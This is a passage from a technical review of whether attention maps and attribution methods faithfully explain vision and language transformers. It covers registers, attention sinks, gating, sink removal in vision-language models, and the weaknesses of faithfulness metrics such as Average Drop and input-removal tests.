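An attention map over the image shows only the weights in the first sum. The two smaller models gave most of their attention to patches, while the two larger ones gave more to registers. In the largest model, the split varied a great deal between images, and for some images the patches received almost no attention.

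A large weight can go with a small effect, so Lappe and Giese also measured what each group of tokens contributed. They set the weights of either the patches or the registers to zero and compared the result with the unaltered output. Their measure, centred kernel alignment, indicates whether two sets of vectors for the same images produce the same pattern of similarities between those images. If the rows of $X$ and $Y$ are the two sets of vectors, each centred on its mean,

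$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\text{tr}(XX^{T}YY^{T})}{\sqrt{\text{tr}(XX^{T}XX^{T})\;\text{tr}(YY^{T}YY^{T})}}$$

which is 1 when the patterns match exactly. In the two smaller models, the patches alone reproduced the pattern of the full output almost perfectly. The match got worse as the models grew, and in the largest one the registers alone came closer to the full output than the patches did.

A classification test gave the same result. Lappe and Giese trained a classifier on the full output, using one image for each of 1,000 classes, then tested it on outputs computed from patches or registers alone. For the two larger models, it did poorly with patches alone, so the information that identified the object was not coming from the patches that the final map displays.

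Registers can carry information about a particular image even though they hardly differ between images. In the largest model, the longest register vector had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 across images, but Lappe and Giese found that a few enormous components account for this figure. Layer normalisation shrinks those components before the attention module computes keys and values, so the smaller differences can still matter. This is compatible with the nearly constant broadcasts that Fesser and colleagues observed, since those came from particular heads, whereas Lappe and Giese measured the combined output of the final attention layer.

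Lappe and Giese illustrate the problem with an image for which the largest model with registers produces a clean, convincing map. The weighted sum of the patches on that map had a cosine similarity of −0.0092 with the total output, so the two vectors were nearly perpendicular. The patches may still have affected the output. If the patches contributed (1, 0) and the registers (−1, 3), the total would be (0, 3), which is perpendicular to the patches' contribution, but removing that contribution would change the total to (−1, 3). Lappe and Giese also note that the disconnect is not this large for every image. The comparisons over many images are better evidence.

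Removing the registers would not solve the problem, because the class token can store global information itself and carry it past the attention module through the residual connection. Lappe and Giese compared the length of the vector carried over by this connection with that of the patches' contribution in the original DINOv2 models, which have no registers. Both were substantial in the three smaller models, but the carried-over vector dominated in the largest, where the last layer made only small corrections to the class token. Patches alone again failed to reproduce the full output in the larger models.

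Lappe and Giese suspect that very large models have enough capacity to finish computing a description of the image before the last layer. They recommend building models without registers and without a class token in the hidden layers, and constraining patches directly so they keep local information. They did not train such a model, so the loss in accuracy is unknown.

These results apply only to the final layer of one model family. The registers and the class token must have obtained their information from the image in earlier layers, so some image regions did determine the output, but the last layer's map is the wrong place to look for them. In the smaller models, the patches as a group do account for the output, but this does not show that the attention weights rank individual patches correctly.

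### Gates

A gate lets a head add nothing without needing a sink. Zihan Qiu and colleagues introduced the version that most recent studies use in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025). The module first computes the context vector $c_i$ for position $i$ in the usual way. It then computes a gate from that position's own input $x_i$ and multiplies the two element by element:

$$g_i = \sigma(W x_i), \qquad \tilde{c}_i = g_i \odot c_i$$

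Here $W$ is a learned matrix and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. The output layer combines the gated vectors of all the heads, and the residual connection adds the result to $x_i$. When the gate is near zero, the head contributes almost nothing, whatever its attention weights are.

Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter language models from scratch to test which features of the gate matter. They report the sink ratio, which measures how widespread sinks are, and perplexity, which measures error in predicting text.

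| Gate | What determines its value | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| One per vector component | Current representation | 4.5% | 10.0 |
| One per head | Current representation | 6.4% | 10.1 |
| One per token | Current representation | 31.2% | 10.2 |
| One per vector component | Nothing (fixed after training) | 42.2% | 10.1 |
| One per head | Nothing (fixed after training) | 41.3% | 10.1 |
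| One per token | Nothing (fixed after training) | 44.3% | 10.2 |
| Positional gate | Position in the text | 41.1% | 10.1 |
| Token-embedding gate | Word embedding | 31.1% | 10.0 |

Gates removed most sinks only when the gates depended on the current representation and acted on heads or components separately. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks serve as a substitute for gates, and that models don't learn them when a gate is built in. This fits the account of no-operation sinks, in which a sink turns a head off for some queries and not others. Perplexity hardly changed, so the sinks were not necessary for predicting text.

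Changes other than gating also made sinks rarer. When Sun and colleagues computed the training loss only on predictions with at least 1,024 tokens of context, the sink ratio fell from 46.0% to 13.0% at the same perplexity. Shrinking each head's vectors from 128 to 8 components cut the ratio to 4.1%, but perplexity rose to 11.3. A low sink ratio is therefore weak evidence that a model is easier to explain.

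Gating can even make a map more misleading. Suppose the three-token classifier's head has a gate of 0.02. Its weights and map stay the same, but its contribution falls from 0.40 to 0.008. Without a gate, a head with nothing to add would put most of its weight on a sink, a pattern an experienced reader might recognise. A gated head's map can instead look informative while the head contributes almost nothing. Anyone who displays attention weights from a gated network therefore needs to account for the gate values.

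In vision transformers, gating also changed which sinks appeared. Fesser and colleagues trained four versions of the same model on ImageNet. Some included a global pathway, which computes one summary of all the tokens and adds it to each token. The summary has no position in the sequence, so tokens cannot attend to it. During training, a penalty discouraged the attention modules from adding the same vector to every token. The table shows the average number of sinks per image.

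| Version | No-operation sinks | Broadcast sinks | Broadcast sinks, strict count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Gate | 0.00 | 3.80 | 1.56 |
| Global pathway and penalty | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Gate, global pathway and penalty | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.31 |

The main count includes a head if at least 90% of its queries place half or more of their attention on the same token. The strict count requires this of every query. Gating removed the no-operation sinks in the main count, but under the strict count the standard model has at most 0.02 of them per image, so there was almost nothing to remove. The rise in broadcast sinks is better supported because it is large under both counts. Each row comes from a single trained model, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

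Fesser and colleagues infer that a network given a new way to suppress a head's output may also reorganise how it shares information. About half of the gated model's sinks were on the class token, which a map of the patches would not show. The rest were on patches, so this gate probably added bright spots to some maps.

The global pathway removed most of these broadcast sinks by moving shared information out of attention. As with registers, this removes a bright spot from the map but also hides a computation from the reader. Without gating, the pathway and its penalty lowered ImageNet accuracy from 60.2% to 54.9%, while the combination with gating reached 60.6%. The penalised models also started training with different layer scaling, so the pathway may not be responsible for the whole difference.

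### Removing sinks from vision-language models

The clearest demonstration that a map can change while the answer stays the same comes from models that answer questions about images. In October 2026, Zhang, Martin and colleagues studied ten such models in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*. They defined a visual sink as an image token outside the object in question that receives at least 100 times the attention it would get if attention were uniform. In seven of the models, these sinks received between a quarter and four fifths of the attention on the image. Replacing the question with a generic prompt left the set of sinks mostly unchanged.

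Language models usually have a text sink, often the first token, whose key vector attracts every query. An image token becomes a sink when its key points in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues tested this in four models by giving eight random image tokens the text sink's key. Those tokens then took 91% to 97% of the attention on the image.

To remove the sinks, they changed only the part of each sink's key that lies along the direction $\hat{u}$ of the text sink's key:

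$$k_j \leftarrow k_j - \left(k_j \cdot \hat{u} - m\right)\hat{u}$$

where $m$ is the median of $k_i \cdot \hat{u}$ over all the image tokens. The queries and value vectors stayed the same. The table shows the effect on questions about small details in large photographs. The divergence in the last column is 0 when the probabilities of the first word of the answer do not change at all.

| Model | Largest share of image attention on one token | Most-attended token lies on the object | Same answer as before | Divergence |
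|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 25% → 4% | 0% → 47% | 99% | 0.004 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 24% → 5% | 0% → 41% | 98% | 0.003 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 34% → 5% | 0% → 72% | 94% | 0.001 |
| Pixtral-12B | 57% → 2% | 0% → 16% | 97% | 0.002 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 15% → 13% | 1% → 0% | 85% | 0.531 |

In the first four models, the maps changed sharply, but accuracy moved by at most three percentage points. The object gained no attention, because the weight the sinks lost went back to the text sink. The object became the brightest part of the map only because the parts that had been brighter lost attention.

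The answers survived because the image sinks' value vectors added little to the output. At the layer where sinks were strongest, they held 29% to 77% of the attention on the image in these four models, but the vector they contributed was only 3% to 16% as long as the attention module's output. Leaving these sinks off the map therefore brings it closer to what the image tokens contribute. The map is still incomplete because a heatmap of the image cannot show the text sink, whose contribution was 38% to 66% as long as the output.

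Gemma-4 is an exception, and deleting every bright spot from its attention maps would make them easier to read but less faithful. Most of its layers attend only to a limited stretch of preceding tokens, which usually excludes the text sink. Its image sinks have value vectors of ordinary size, and their contribution was at least as long as the whole output vector, with other tokens partly cancelling it. Subtracting that contribution drastically changed the output's direction, so a cleaned map would hide the tokens those layers depend on most.

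The edit also lowered accuracy from 68% to 61% in Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model with only weak sinks, because it altered tokens that were not really sinks and created a new sink. Restricting the edit to the upper three quarters of the layers brought accuracy back to 65%, within the variation between runs.

### Have researchers tested the cleaner maps by removing inputs?

A direct test would be to rank patches by raw attention, hide the highest-ranked ones, and check whether the output changes more when the network has registers or gates. Studies of these components mostly report other measurements. Sun and colleagues measured sinks, activation sizes and perplexity. Fesser and colleagues measured how many sinks appeared and how useful the model's representations were for other tasks.

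Jiang and colleagues scored the maps themselves against human-drawn object outlines, which measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Adding a register without retraining raised the average overlap between map and object from 34.7% to 40.0% in OpenCLIP and from 38.3% to 38.9% in DINOv2. The DINOv2 model trained with registers scored only 33.9%, although its maps classified more pixels correctly (91.4% against 87.6%). The benefit of trained registers is therefore mixed even for plausibility.

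Zhang and colleagues came closer to an input-removal test. They ranked the image tokens in Qwen3-VL-8B by attention partway through the network, then kept only the top half or quarter from that layer on. The model was right 73% of the time with either the raw or the cleaned map, and every answer stayed the same. This confirms that the sinks were dispensable, since the cleaned ranking dropped them when only a quarter of the tokens were kept. It gives no reason to prefer the cleaned ranking, because the raw one preserved the answers equally well. The model may already have extracted the information it needed from the image by that layer.

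Zhang and colleagues' other experiment did find a difference between raw and cleaned maps. When a model became uncertain while reasoning, they gave it an enlarged crop of the region with the most attention. Over 28 combinations of model and benchmark, crops chosen from cleaned maps raised accuracy by 4.1 points on average, compared with 2.9 for raw maps. On the detail questions, crops from Qwen3-VL-8B's raw maps missed the relevant object 78% of the time, compared with 10% for cleaned maps. Cleaned maps are clearly better for finding where to zoom in. But the crop supplies detail that the model may not have seen before, so a gain in accuracy does not show which regions the model had been relying on.

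The register that Jiang and colleagues add after training would suit a proper removal test, because it leaves the network's parameters identical and its accuracy almost unchanged. A difference in removal scores would then be much easier to attribute to the register. A network trained with registers differs in all its parameters from one trained without them, so a difference in scores could come from the networks rather than the maps.

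## Can current measures tell a faithful design from an unfaithful one?

Most standard measures cannot separate how faithful a design's explanations are from how its network combines inputs and reacts to masking. An experimenter can compare two attribution methods on the same trained network, but comparing two designs requires two networks, so all three properties can affect the difference in scores. Tests that train the network on masked inputs beforehand separate these effects better, as do tests that plant a known answer in the data, but researchers have hardly applied either kind to the parts of an attention module.

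### Perfect explanations with unequal scores

The difficulty appears even in models simple enough to explain exactly. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, give the example of two linear models with four inputs, each either 0 or 1:

$$f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4, \qquad f_2 = 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$$

When every input is 1, both models output 1, and each coefficient equals its input's contribution. An explanation that lists the coefficients is therefore perfectly faithful to either model. Removing the inputs one at a time, from most to least important, lowers the output of $f_1$ by a cumulative 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, so its averaged comprehensiveness is 0.75. For $f_2$ the cumulative drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, and the average is 0.90. The second model scores higher only because it relies on fewer inputs.

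Interactions between inputs can distort the scores further. Suppose one model outputs 0.7 if $x_1$ or $x_2$ is present, plus 0.3 if $x_3$ or $x_4$ is. Another model has the same coefficients but requires both inputs of each pair. Removing one input of a pair doesn't change the "or" model's output, so its best possible ranking scores only 0.60, which is lower than the 0.65 for the worst possible ranking of the "and" model.

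Trained networks differ in the same way. On one dataset, Edin and colleagues found that the highest attainable score averaged 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. They list eleven published studies that compare such scores across models. Their remedy is to rescale each score $S$ by the lowest and highest scores that any ranking could achieve for that model and input:

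$$S_{\text{norm}} = \frac{S - S_{\min}}{S_{\max} - S_{\min}}$$

Finding the exact limits means trying every order of removal, which is feasible only for very short texts, so longer ones require an approximate search. In tests on twelve language models, rescaling could change which model appeared to have the most faithful explanations. But the limits are also computed from masked inputs, so rescaling does not correct for a network that behaves unusually when inputs are masked.

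### Inputs unlike the training data

If a network was trained without images containing black squares, covering part of an image with one may change the network's output because of the square itself, whatever it covers. This out-of-distribution problem is worse when comparing designs, because masking disrupts some networks more than others.

In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) divided each ImageNet photograph into 16 patches and blanked out whichever patch reduced accuracy most. Accuracy fell by 34.2 percentage points for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and by 23.5 for the vision transformer ViT-B/16. After further training on images with blanked patches, the losses were 23.0 and 18.2 points. About a third of ResNet-50's original loss therefore came from its lack of training on blank patches, compared with under a quarter of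 ViT-B/16's.

ROAR addresses the problem by retraining the network after each removal, but retraining creates new difficulties. Each attribution method removes different pixels, so each produces a different retrained network. The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class, since a bird-shaped hole still shows that the image contained a bird. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) adds that a retrained network may switch to another feature that predicts the label equally well. Its accuracy would then stay the same, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the original network had not used the removed feature.

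*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of interventions and the model was trained on, or regularised for, the kinds of altered input that the test uses. Most input-removal results about attention do not meet the second condition.

### A protocol for comparing networks

Hesse and colleagues designed their protocol to meet this condition without ROAR's side effects. They trained each network for 30 more epochs (passes through the training data), blanking one random patch in half of the images. Because the patch is chosen independently of the image and the attribution method, the network cannot infer the class from the mask, and the same network can be used for every method.

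They then blanked each of the 16 patches in turn and recorded how far the score for the correct class fell. For image $x$ and patch $m$, let $d_m$ be this fall and $a_m$ the sum of the attribution scores inside the patch. The quality of an attribution method is the average over all images of

$$r\big((a_1, \ldots, a_{16}),\, (d_1, \ldots, d_{16})\big)$$

where $r$ is Spearman's rank correlation. Only the order of the patches matters, so a network whose outputs merely vary over a wider range gains nothing. Both of the linear models above would get a perfect score of 1.

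Hesse and colleagues' test would still have no effects to rank for the "or" model, because removing any single input leaves its output unchanged. They acknowledge that they test patches only one at a time. The extra training could also alter what a network relies on. However, it hardly changed accuracy (from 76.1% to 76.9% for ResNet-50), and the retrained network's confidence was much closer to the original's than to that of a different architecture.

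The evaluation covered 23 attribution methods, including two networks with built-in explanations. On ResNet-50, the general method with the highest correlation was Integrated Gradients with a uniform baseline, at 0.255, followed by Grad-CAM at 0.236. RISE, which masks random parts of an image and observes the output, reached 0.131, and input times gradient only 0.070. Even the leading methods had low correlations. Without the extra training, Grad-CAM would have scored well above Integrated Gradients (0.342 against 0.261), so unfamiliar inputs would have changed which method ranked higher.

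BagNet-33, one of the self-explaining networks, scored 0.797. It classifies small regions separately and averages the results, much like the additive classifiers used in pathology. Blanking one patch at a time suits such a network especially well because its regions hardly interact. BagNet-33's accuracy was 68.4%, about eight points below ResNet-50's.

### Which design choices helped

Hesse and colleagues count a design as better when most attribution methods score higher on it. They report the direction of each effect rather than its exact size. The table also gives the networks' accuracy after the extra training.

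| Change of design | Attribution quality | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to VGG-16, an older convolutional network | Higher | 76.9% → 72.1% |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-B/16 | Lower | 76.9% → 82.7% |
| ResNet with 18 layers to one with 152 | Lower | 70.6% → 78.8% |
| ResNet-50 with wider layers | Lower for almost all methods | 76.9% → 78.5% |
| ResNet-50 without batch normalisation | Higher for all methods | 76.9% → 75.1% |
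| ResNet-50 without batch normalisation or bias terms | Higher again for almost all | 76.9% → 73.3% |

Batch normalisation rescales a layer's outputs using statistics from many training images, and bias terms are constants the network adds regardless of the input. The effects of depth, batch normalisation and bias terms also appeared in VGG networks. In every row, the change moved attribution quality and accuracy in opposite directions, though by varying amounts.

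Only the comparison with ViT-B/16 involves attention. That transformer differs from ResNet-50 in many other ways, so its lower scores do not show that attention caused them. Hesse and colleagues also found that attributions are better when computed before the output layer's softmax, which turns class scores into probabilities, than after it. That softmax does not produce the attention weights. Among the methods made for transformers, attention rollout ranked in the middle on ViT-B/16, while one of Chefer and colleagues' relevance methods tied for first with Integrated Gradients. The study did not vary the attention module's scoring or normalisation function, or add registers or gates.

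A design might also score low because the available attribution methods do not suit it. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* uses RISE as a control for this possibility.

RISE treats every network as a black box, so this 2026 study uses it to separate the effect of the architecture from that of the explanation method. The control is imperfect because RISE's scores agreed only weakly with patch effects, even on ResNet-50.

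### Thirteen methods on eight backbones

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, August 2026) is a larger comparison that applied 13 attribution methods to ResNet-50 and seven networks from the vision-transformer family, using the same 1,000 images. The study did not train the networks on masked images, so the out-of-distribution problem remains.

One measure, Faithfulness Correlation, alters random groups of pixels and tests whether groups with higher attribution scores have larger effects on the output. Its average for each combination of method and backbone lay between −0.072 and 0.085, where 1 would be perfect. A test of whether some methods consistently ranked above others gave p = 0.57, so differences at least this large would be unsurprising if all the methods were equally good.

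This is largely because Nishankar and colleagues altered only 20 groups of pixels per image, instead of the software's default of 100. A correlation computed from 20 unrelated pairs of numbers has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{19} \approx 0.23$, which is close to how much the scores for individual images varied (0.22 to 0.25). Each group also contained only 224 of an image's 50,176 pixels, so altering it probably changed the output very little. The result strongly suggests that this configuration measures faithfulness poorly, but it is only weak evidence that the methods are equally faithful.

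On a related measure, Faithfulness Estimate, Grad-CAM scored 0.229 with ResNet-50 and −0.093 with MaxViT-S. The differences between methods on this measure were not quite significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.055).

Localisation, which measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, did separate the methods, but their order changed with the backbone. Nishankar and colleagues checked whether the brightest point of each map fell inside a box around the object. The rankings of methods on different backbones had an average correlation of only 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.48), and the correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was 0.17. Grad-CAM's success rate was 98% on ResNet-50 but 55% on EfficientViT-B2. A random point would succeed about 60% of the time because the boxes are large.

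The benchmark offers little evidence about attention maps. Attention rollout requires a class token that attends to the whole image, and only one of the eight backbones, ViT-B/16, has one. Nishankar and colleagues also ran AttnLRP only on ViT-B/16, because AttnLRP has no published rules for the other kinds of attention. They left both methods out of the statistical test. On ViT-B/16, rollout had the lowest Faithfulness Estimate of all 13 methods (−0.120), yet its maps changed least when the researchers slightly altered the image. This stability does not establish faithfulness, because a map that is nearly uniform for every image will be stable whether or not it is faithful.

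All the results come from a single random seed. The backbones range from about 9 to 88 million parameters, which makes it hard to separate the effect of architecture from that of size. Nishankar and colleagues also took the absolute value of every attribution score, which erased the difference between evidence for and against a class. Hesse and colleagues found that removing signs cut the score of their best general method from 0.255 to 0.125. Taking absolute values also makes it impossible to detect the polarity violations that Liu and colleagues found common measures already miss.

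### What replaces a missing patch

The way image patches are removed can determine whether an explanation looks informative, even when the network and the maps stay the same. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested seven explanation methods on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or free of lesions. They removed patches by making them black, white or as dark as the darkest point of the scan, or by excluding them from the attention calculation. The table shows the area under the deletion curve for some of the methods, where lower is better.

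| Order of removal | Black | Darkest value in scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Rollout weighted by gradients | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, all the methods scored about the same as random removal. The black value lay outside the range of the test scans, and Poolpol and colleagues suspect that the black patches damaged the prediction regardless of which patches they replaced. Attention masking separated good maps from random ones much more clearly. The two leading methods swapped ranks between columns, but the differences between them are too small to be very meaningful.

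Hesse and colleagues' results suggest that training networks on images with replaced patches reduces this dependence on the replacement. When they trained and tested their networks with random noise or a blurred image instead of blank patches, the ranking of attribution methods hardly changed (correlations of 0.99 and 0.96 with the original ranking).

Poolpol and colleagues consider attention masking the most principled way to remove a patch from a transformer, but it would be a poor basis for comparing designs. It can't be used on a convolutional network, which has no attention to mask. It would also disturb softmax and sigmoid modules differently, even if their maps were equally faithful, because removing a position increases the remaining softmax weights but doesn't change the remaining sigmoid weights.

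Comparisons with gradient methods can be unfair to attention, because gradient methods explain a particular class, whereas an attention map is the same for every class. Under attention masking in this study, where lower scores are better, last-layer attention scored 0.407 and ordinary rollout 0.413, better than random removal but well behind the leading gradient methods. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged the gradient-based maps over all three classes, gradient-weighted rollout worsened from 0.336 to 0.409 and Grad-CAM from 0.336 to 0.475. Much of their advantage over attention thus came from explaining a specific class, although averaging may also have discarded other useful information. The test set contained only 116 scans, and the classifier was right on 57% of them.

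### How much of the input remains

Tests on language models can give an explanation a better score simply because it keeps more words. In one common version, the experimenter keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score, so a method that gives every word a high score removes few words. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that random scores kept an average of 80 words of a film review, compared with 20 for DeepLIFT, a gradient-based method, and 8 for value zeroing, which measures the effect of blanking each token's value vector. On the sufficiency version of this test, where higher is better, random scores got 0.132, DeepLIFT 0.087, attention 0.052 and value zeroing 0.032.

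Huang and Chan correct for this by raising all the scores in a text to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share $\pi$ of its $m$ words:

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Scores of 0.64, 0.36 and 0.04, for example, would keep 35% of a three-word text on average. With $\alpha = 0.5$ they become 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 and keep 53%, while the words' ranking by score stays the same. Huang and Chan repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and report the area under the resulting curve.

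With this correction, last-layer attention beat random scores on sufficiency in both Llama-3.1-8B (0.493 against 0.427) and Mistral-7B (0.461 against 0.365). On comprehensiveness, attention and random scores were close in both Llama (0.768 against 0.779) and Mistral (0.507 against 0.499). The Llama average depends heavily on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. On the other four datasets, attention averaged 0.567 and random scores 0.502. Most methods beat random scores only when more than half of the words remained.

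The correction makes methods comparable within a model but not across models. On BoolQ, random scores had a comprehensiveness of 1.888 in Llama and 0.403 in Mistral. Because random scores explain neither model, this difference can only reflect how the two models react to missing words. Comparisons of designs with such a measure should therefore report the score of a random explanation for each model.

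Huang and Chan also distinguish two ways of running the test. The model can compute new attention weights for the damaged text or reuse those from the original text, so that the damage acts mainly through the value vectors. When they reused the weights, several methods outperformed raw attention, and they conclude that some heavily attended words had little effect on the output. Reusing the weights tests how the network used them, while recomputing them also tests how the weights would change in response to the damage.

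### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can plant shortcuts in the data so that they don't have to guess which inputs a network uses. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues added artificial tokens to real texts and made the label depend on them. In the simplest case, a single token determined the label. In others, a token mattered only if a second one was present, or the label depended on the order of two tokens.

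Bastings and colleagues tested the networks on new altered texts to verify that they had learned these rules. They required near-perfect accuracy from networks trained on a mixture of ordinary and altered texts, and accuracy no better than chance from networks trained only on the ordinary texts. The networks averaged over 99.9% and 50% respectively, so the planted tokens must have determined the predictions. The researchers could then count how often an attribution method ranked those tokens highest.

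The best method depended on the network. Ranking tokens by the length of their gradient vectors found 87–100% of the planted tokens in BERT, but only about half of them in an LSTM when the shortcut used two tokens. Input times gradient found all the single-token shortcuts in the LSTM, but only 29–59% of them in BERT. An experimenter's choice between these two methods would therefore determine which network seemed easier to explain. Each result came from a single training run.

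In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) obtain certainty in the opposite way, by making it impossible for some inputs to affect a given output. They place four photographs in a grid and disconnect the network's output for one photograph from the other three, so any attribution to those three is an error. They also found that some differences between attribution methods largely vanish when all the methods explain the same layers. Attention maps are similarly hard to compare with other methods, because an attention map describes one layer while many other methods explain the whole network. However, Rao et al.'s experiments covered only convolutional networks.

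Zhou and colleagues tested attention weights, which Bastings and colleagues did not, using a BiLSTM like the one Wiegreffe and Pinter used. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. Because the labels were random, nothing else in a review could predict them. The classifier was right more than 97% of the time, so it must have relied on the articles. Yet the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words, received only 8.6% of the attention.

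In a harder version, the articles in one half of each review matched the label and those in the other half were irrelevant. Zhou and colleagues trained each model 11 times, always with accuracy above 97%. When the useful articles were in the first half, they received 15.9% of the attention on average, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points between runs. One run put nearly all its attention on them, but the others did not. When the useful articles were in the second half, they received 12.0% and the irrelevant ones about 12.6%. A researcher who trained only one model could therefore have reached a very different conclusion about its attention map depending on the run.

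This is some of the clearest evidence that attention over words can miss what a classifier uses, but it does not identify which part of the network is responsible. Zhou and colleagues' BiLSTM, like the one Pruthi and colleagues trained, could have copied information about the articles into neighbouring vectors. Zhou and colleagues did not repeat the attention test with an encoder that processes each word separately. That comparison would show how much of the failure came from the encoder, because the right answer would be the same for both networks.

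## How to decide which components are essential

Ntrougkas and colleagues removed or replaced parts of T-TAME, a module trained to produce explanation maps, on three classifiers. Each classifier was frozen, so every version of the module explained the same network, which avoids the problem of comparing different networks. Even so, the same component can look essential, harmful or irrelevant depending on which column of the results one reads.

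### How T-TAME makes a map

T-TAME's "attention mechanism" produces numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply the pixels of an image, whereas attention weights in the usual sense multiply value vectors. The classifier makes its predictions without this mechanism. The classifiers, or backbones, are the convolutional networks VGG-16 and ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16.

The module reads the outputs of three backbone layers. Each output $L_i$ passes through its own feature branch:

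$$A_i = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{BN}(\text{conv}(L_i)) + L_i\big)$$

The convolution (conv) mixes the channels at each location separately, and batch normalisation (BN) rescales each channel. The added $L_i$ is the skip connection, which carries the backbone's features past both operations. The branches enlarge smaller maps to match the largest one. A fusion module then stacks the results, and a second convolution turns them into one map per class. During training, a sigmoid keeps the values between 0 and 1. At test time, the module rescales each map so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1.

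To train the module, Ntrougkas and colleagues multiply each image $I$ by the map $E_y$ for the class $y$ that the backbone predicted. They feed the masked image back into the backbone and minimise

$$-1.5 \log f_y(I \odot E_y) + 2\left(\text{mean}(E^{0.3}) + 0.005\, V(E)\right)$$

Here $f_y$ is the probability of class $y$, and $V$ measures how much neighbouring map values differ. The first term rewards maps that preserve the prediction. The second, which also covers maps for some randomly chosen classes, stops the module from highlighting everything. Because of the exponent, a map value of 0.1 is penalised half as much as a value of 1, so a small region of high values is penalised less than low values spread over a large area.

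Freezing the backbone prevents a false success in which the classifier learns to infer the class from which inputs were selected. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) describes a pixel selector and a classifier that were trained together and recognised handwritten digits with 96% accuracy from a single pixel. The selector had learned to encode the digit in its choice of pixel, and the classifier had learned to decode it. Even with a frozen classifier, the shape of a mask may reveal something about the class.

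### The verdict depends on the threshold

The table gives Average Drop, the percentage of confidence that the backbone loses on the masked image. Lower is better. The 50% and 15% columns give the results when only that top-ranked share of each map's pixels is kept. The VGG-16 column is for the module that takes input from the network's pooling layers.

| Version of the module | ResNet-50, full map | ResNet-50, 50% | ResNet-50, 15% | VGG-16, 15% | ViT-B/16, 15% |
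|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 7.81 | 27.88 | 78.58 | 73.29 | 72.89 |
| No skip connection | 5.70 | 46.58 | 89.32 | 74.85 | 73.00 |
| No skip connection or batch normalisation | 9.29 | 29.43 | 79.81 | 74.58 | 72.98 |
| Sigmoid instead of ReLU | 9.11 | 45.68 | 86.95 | 79.00 | 72.99 |
| Two backbone layers | 9.48 | 27.83 | 77.95 | 71.94 | 73.69 |
| One backbone layer | 11.32 | 29.85 | 79.59 | 74.19 | 72.97 |

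On ResNet-50, the module without a skip connection scores best of the six versions when the full map is used and worst when only 15% of the pixels remain. The skip connection would therefore look either worth removing or essential, depending on which of these scores was considered.

With the full map, a module can score well by barely dimming the image, even if it ranks the pixels poorly. At 15%, it must rank the pixels that matter highest. The version without a skip connection jumps from 5.70 to 46.58 when half the pixels are removed, which suggests that it produced broad maps with a poor ranking.

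*Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (Poppi, Cornia and colleagues, 2021) shows that an uninformative map can get a good full-map score. Its Fake-CAM assigns 1 to every point of the map except the top-left corner, which gets 0. On ResNet-50, Fake-CAM had an Average Drop of 0.38 and an Increase in Confidence of 47.54%, both better than every real method tested. Increase in Confidence is meant to detect maps that highlight everything, but it counts any rise in confidence, however small, so darkening one corner was enough to get a good score. Fake-CAM did do badly on a deletion test, with an area under the curve of 38.06, compared with 13.33 for the best real method.

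In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) checked the measures against known answers. They trained classifiers to recognise geometric shapes on busy backgrounds that gave no clue to the class, so a correct map had to highlight the shape. Of the measures they compared, Average Drop agreed least with the known answers, both on this dataset and on a second artificial one. ROAD, which fills removed pixels with a noisy blend of their surroundings, was much more reliable.

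### When the test resembles the training

The full-map columns also favour what T-TAME is trained to optimise. The first term of the loss falls as $f_y(I \odot E_y)$ rises, and so does Average Drop. A version may score better with the full map only because its training led to a different balance between preserving the prediction and keeping the map small. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) criticises some tests more generally for mainly measuring how closely an explanation method resembles the test.

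Opti-CAM is an extreme example. It adjusts a separate map for each image to maximise the classifier's confidence in the masked image. In *P-TAME* (2025), a follow-up to T-TAME, Opti-CAM had by far the best Average Drop on ResNet-50 with the full map (1.27%) but the worst at 15% (90.00%). It also came last on both ROAD measures.

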